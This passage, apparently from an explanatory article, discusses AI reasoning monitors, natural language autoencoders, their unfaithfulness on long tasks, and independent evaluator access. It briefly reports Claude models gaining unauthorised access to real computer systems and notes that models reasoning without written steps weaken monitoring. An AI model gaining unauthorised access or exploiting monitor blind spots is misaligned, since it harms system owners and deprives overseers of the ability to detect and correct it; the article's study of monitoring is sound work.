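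One motivation is the worry that text will become less informative. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The day before Lindsey's post, AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) repeated the institute's warning that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. Real incidents have added to the demand. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and investigations of such incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

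Even so, the team does not consider its tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. One reason may be that, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note, the training of natural language autoencoders does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. A fluent description of what the model believes could therefore be partly wrong, and a monitor that relied on it alone would sometimes flag an honest model as dishonest or miss a dishonest one. Long tasks make this harder. As Henry notes, Google DeepMind's team wrote in 2025 that most existing techniques work poorly on large models that act in complex environments and reason at length.

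Outsiders would need access to the activations to check how well such monitors work. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators and giving them deeper access to models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get. It set a deadline of 15 December 2026 for a policy proposal on what access they need, who should pay them and how to protect their independence.
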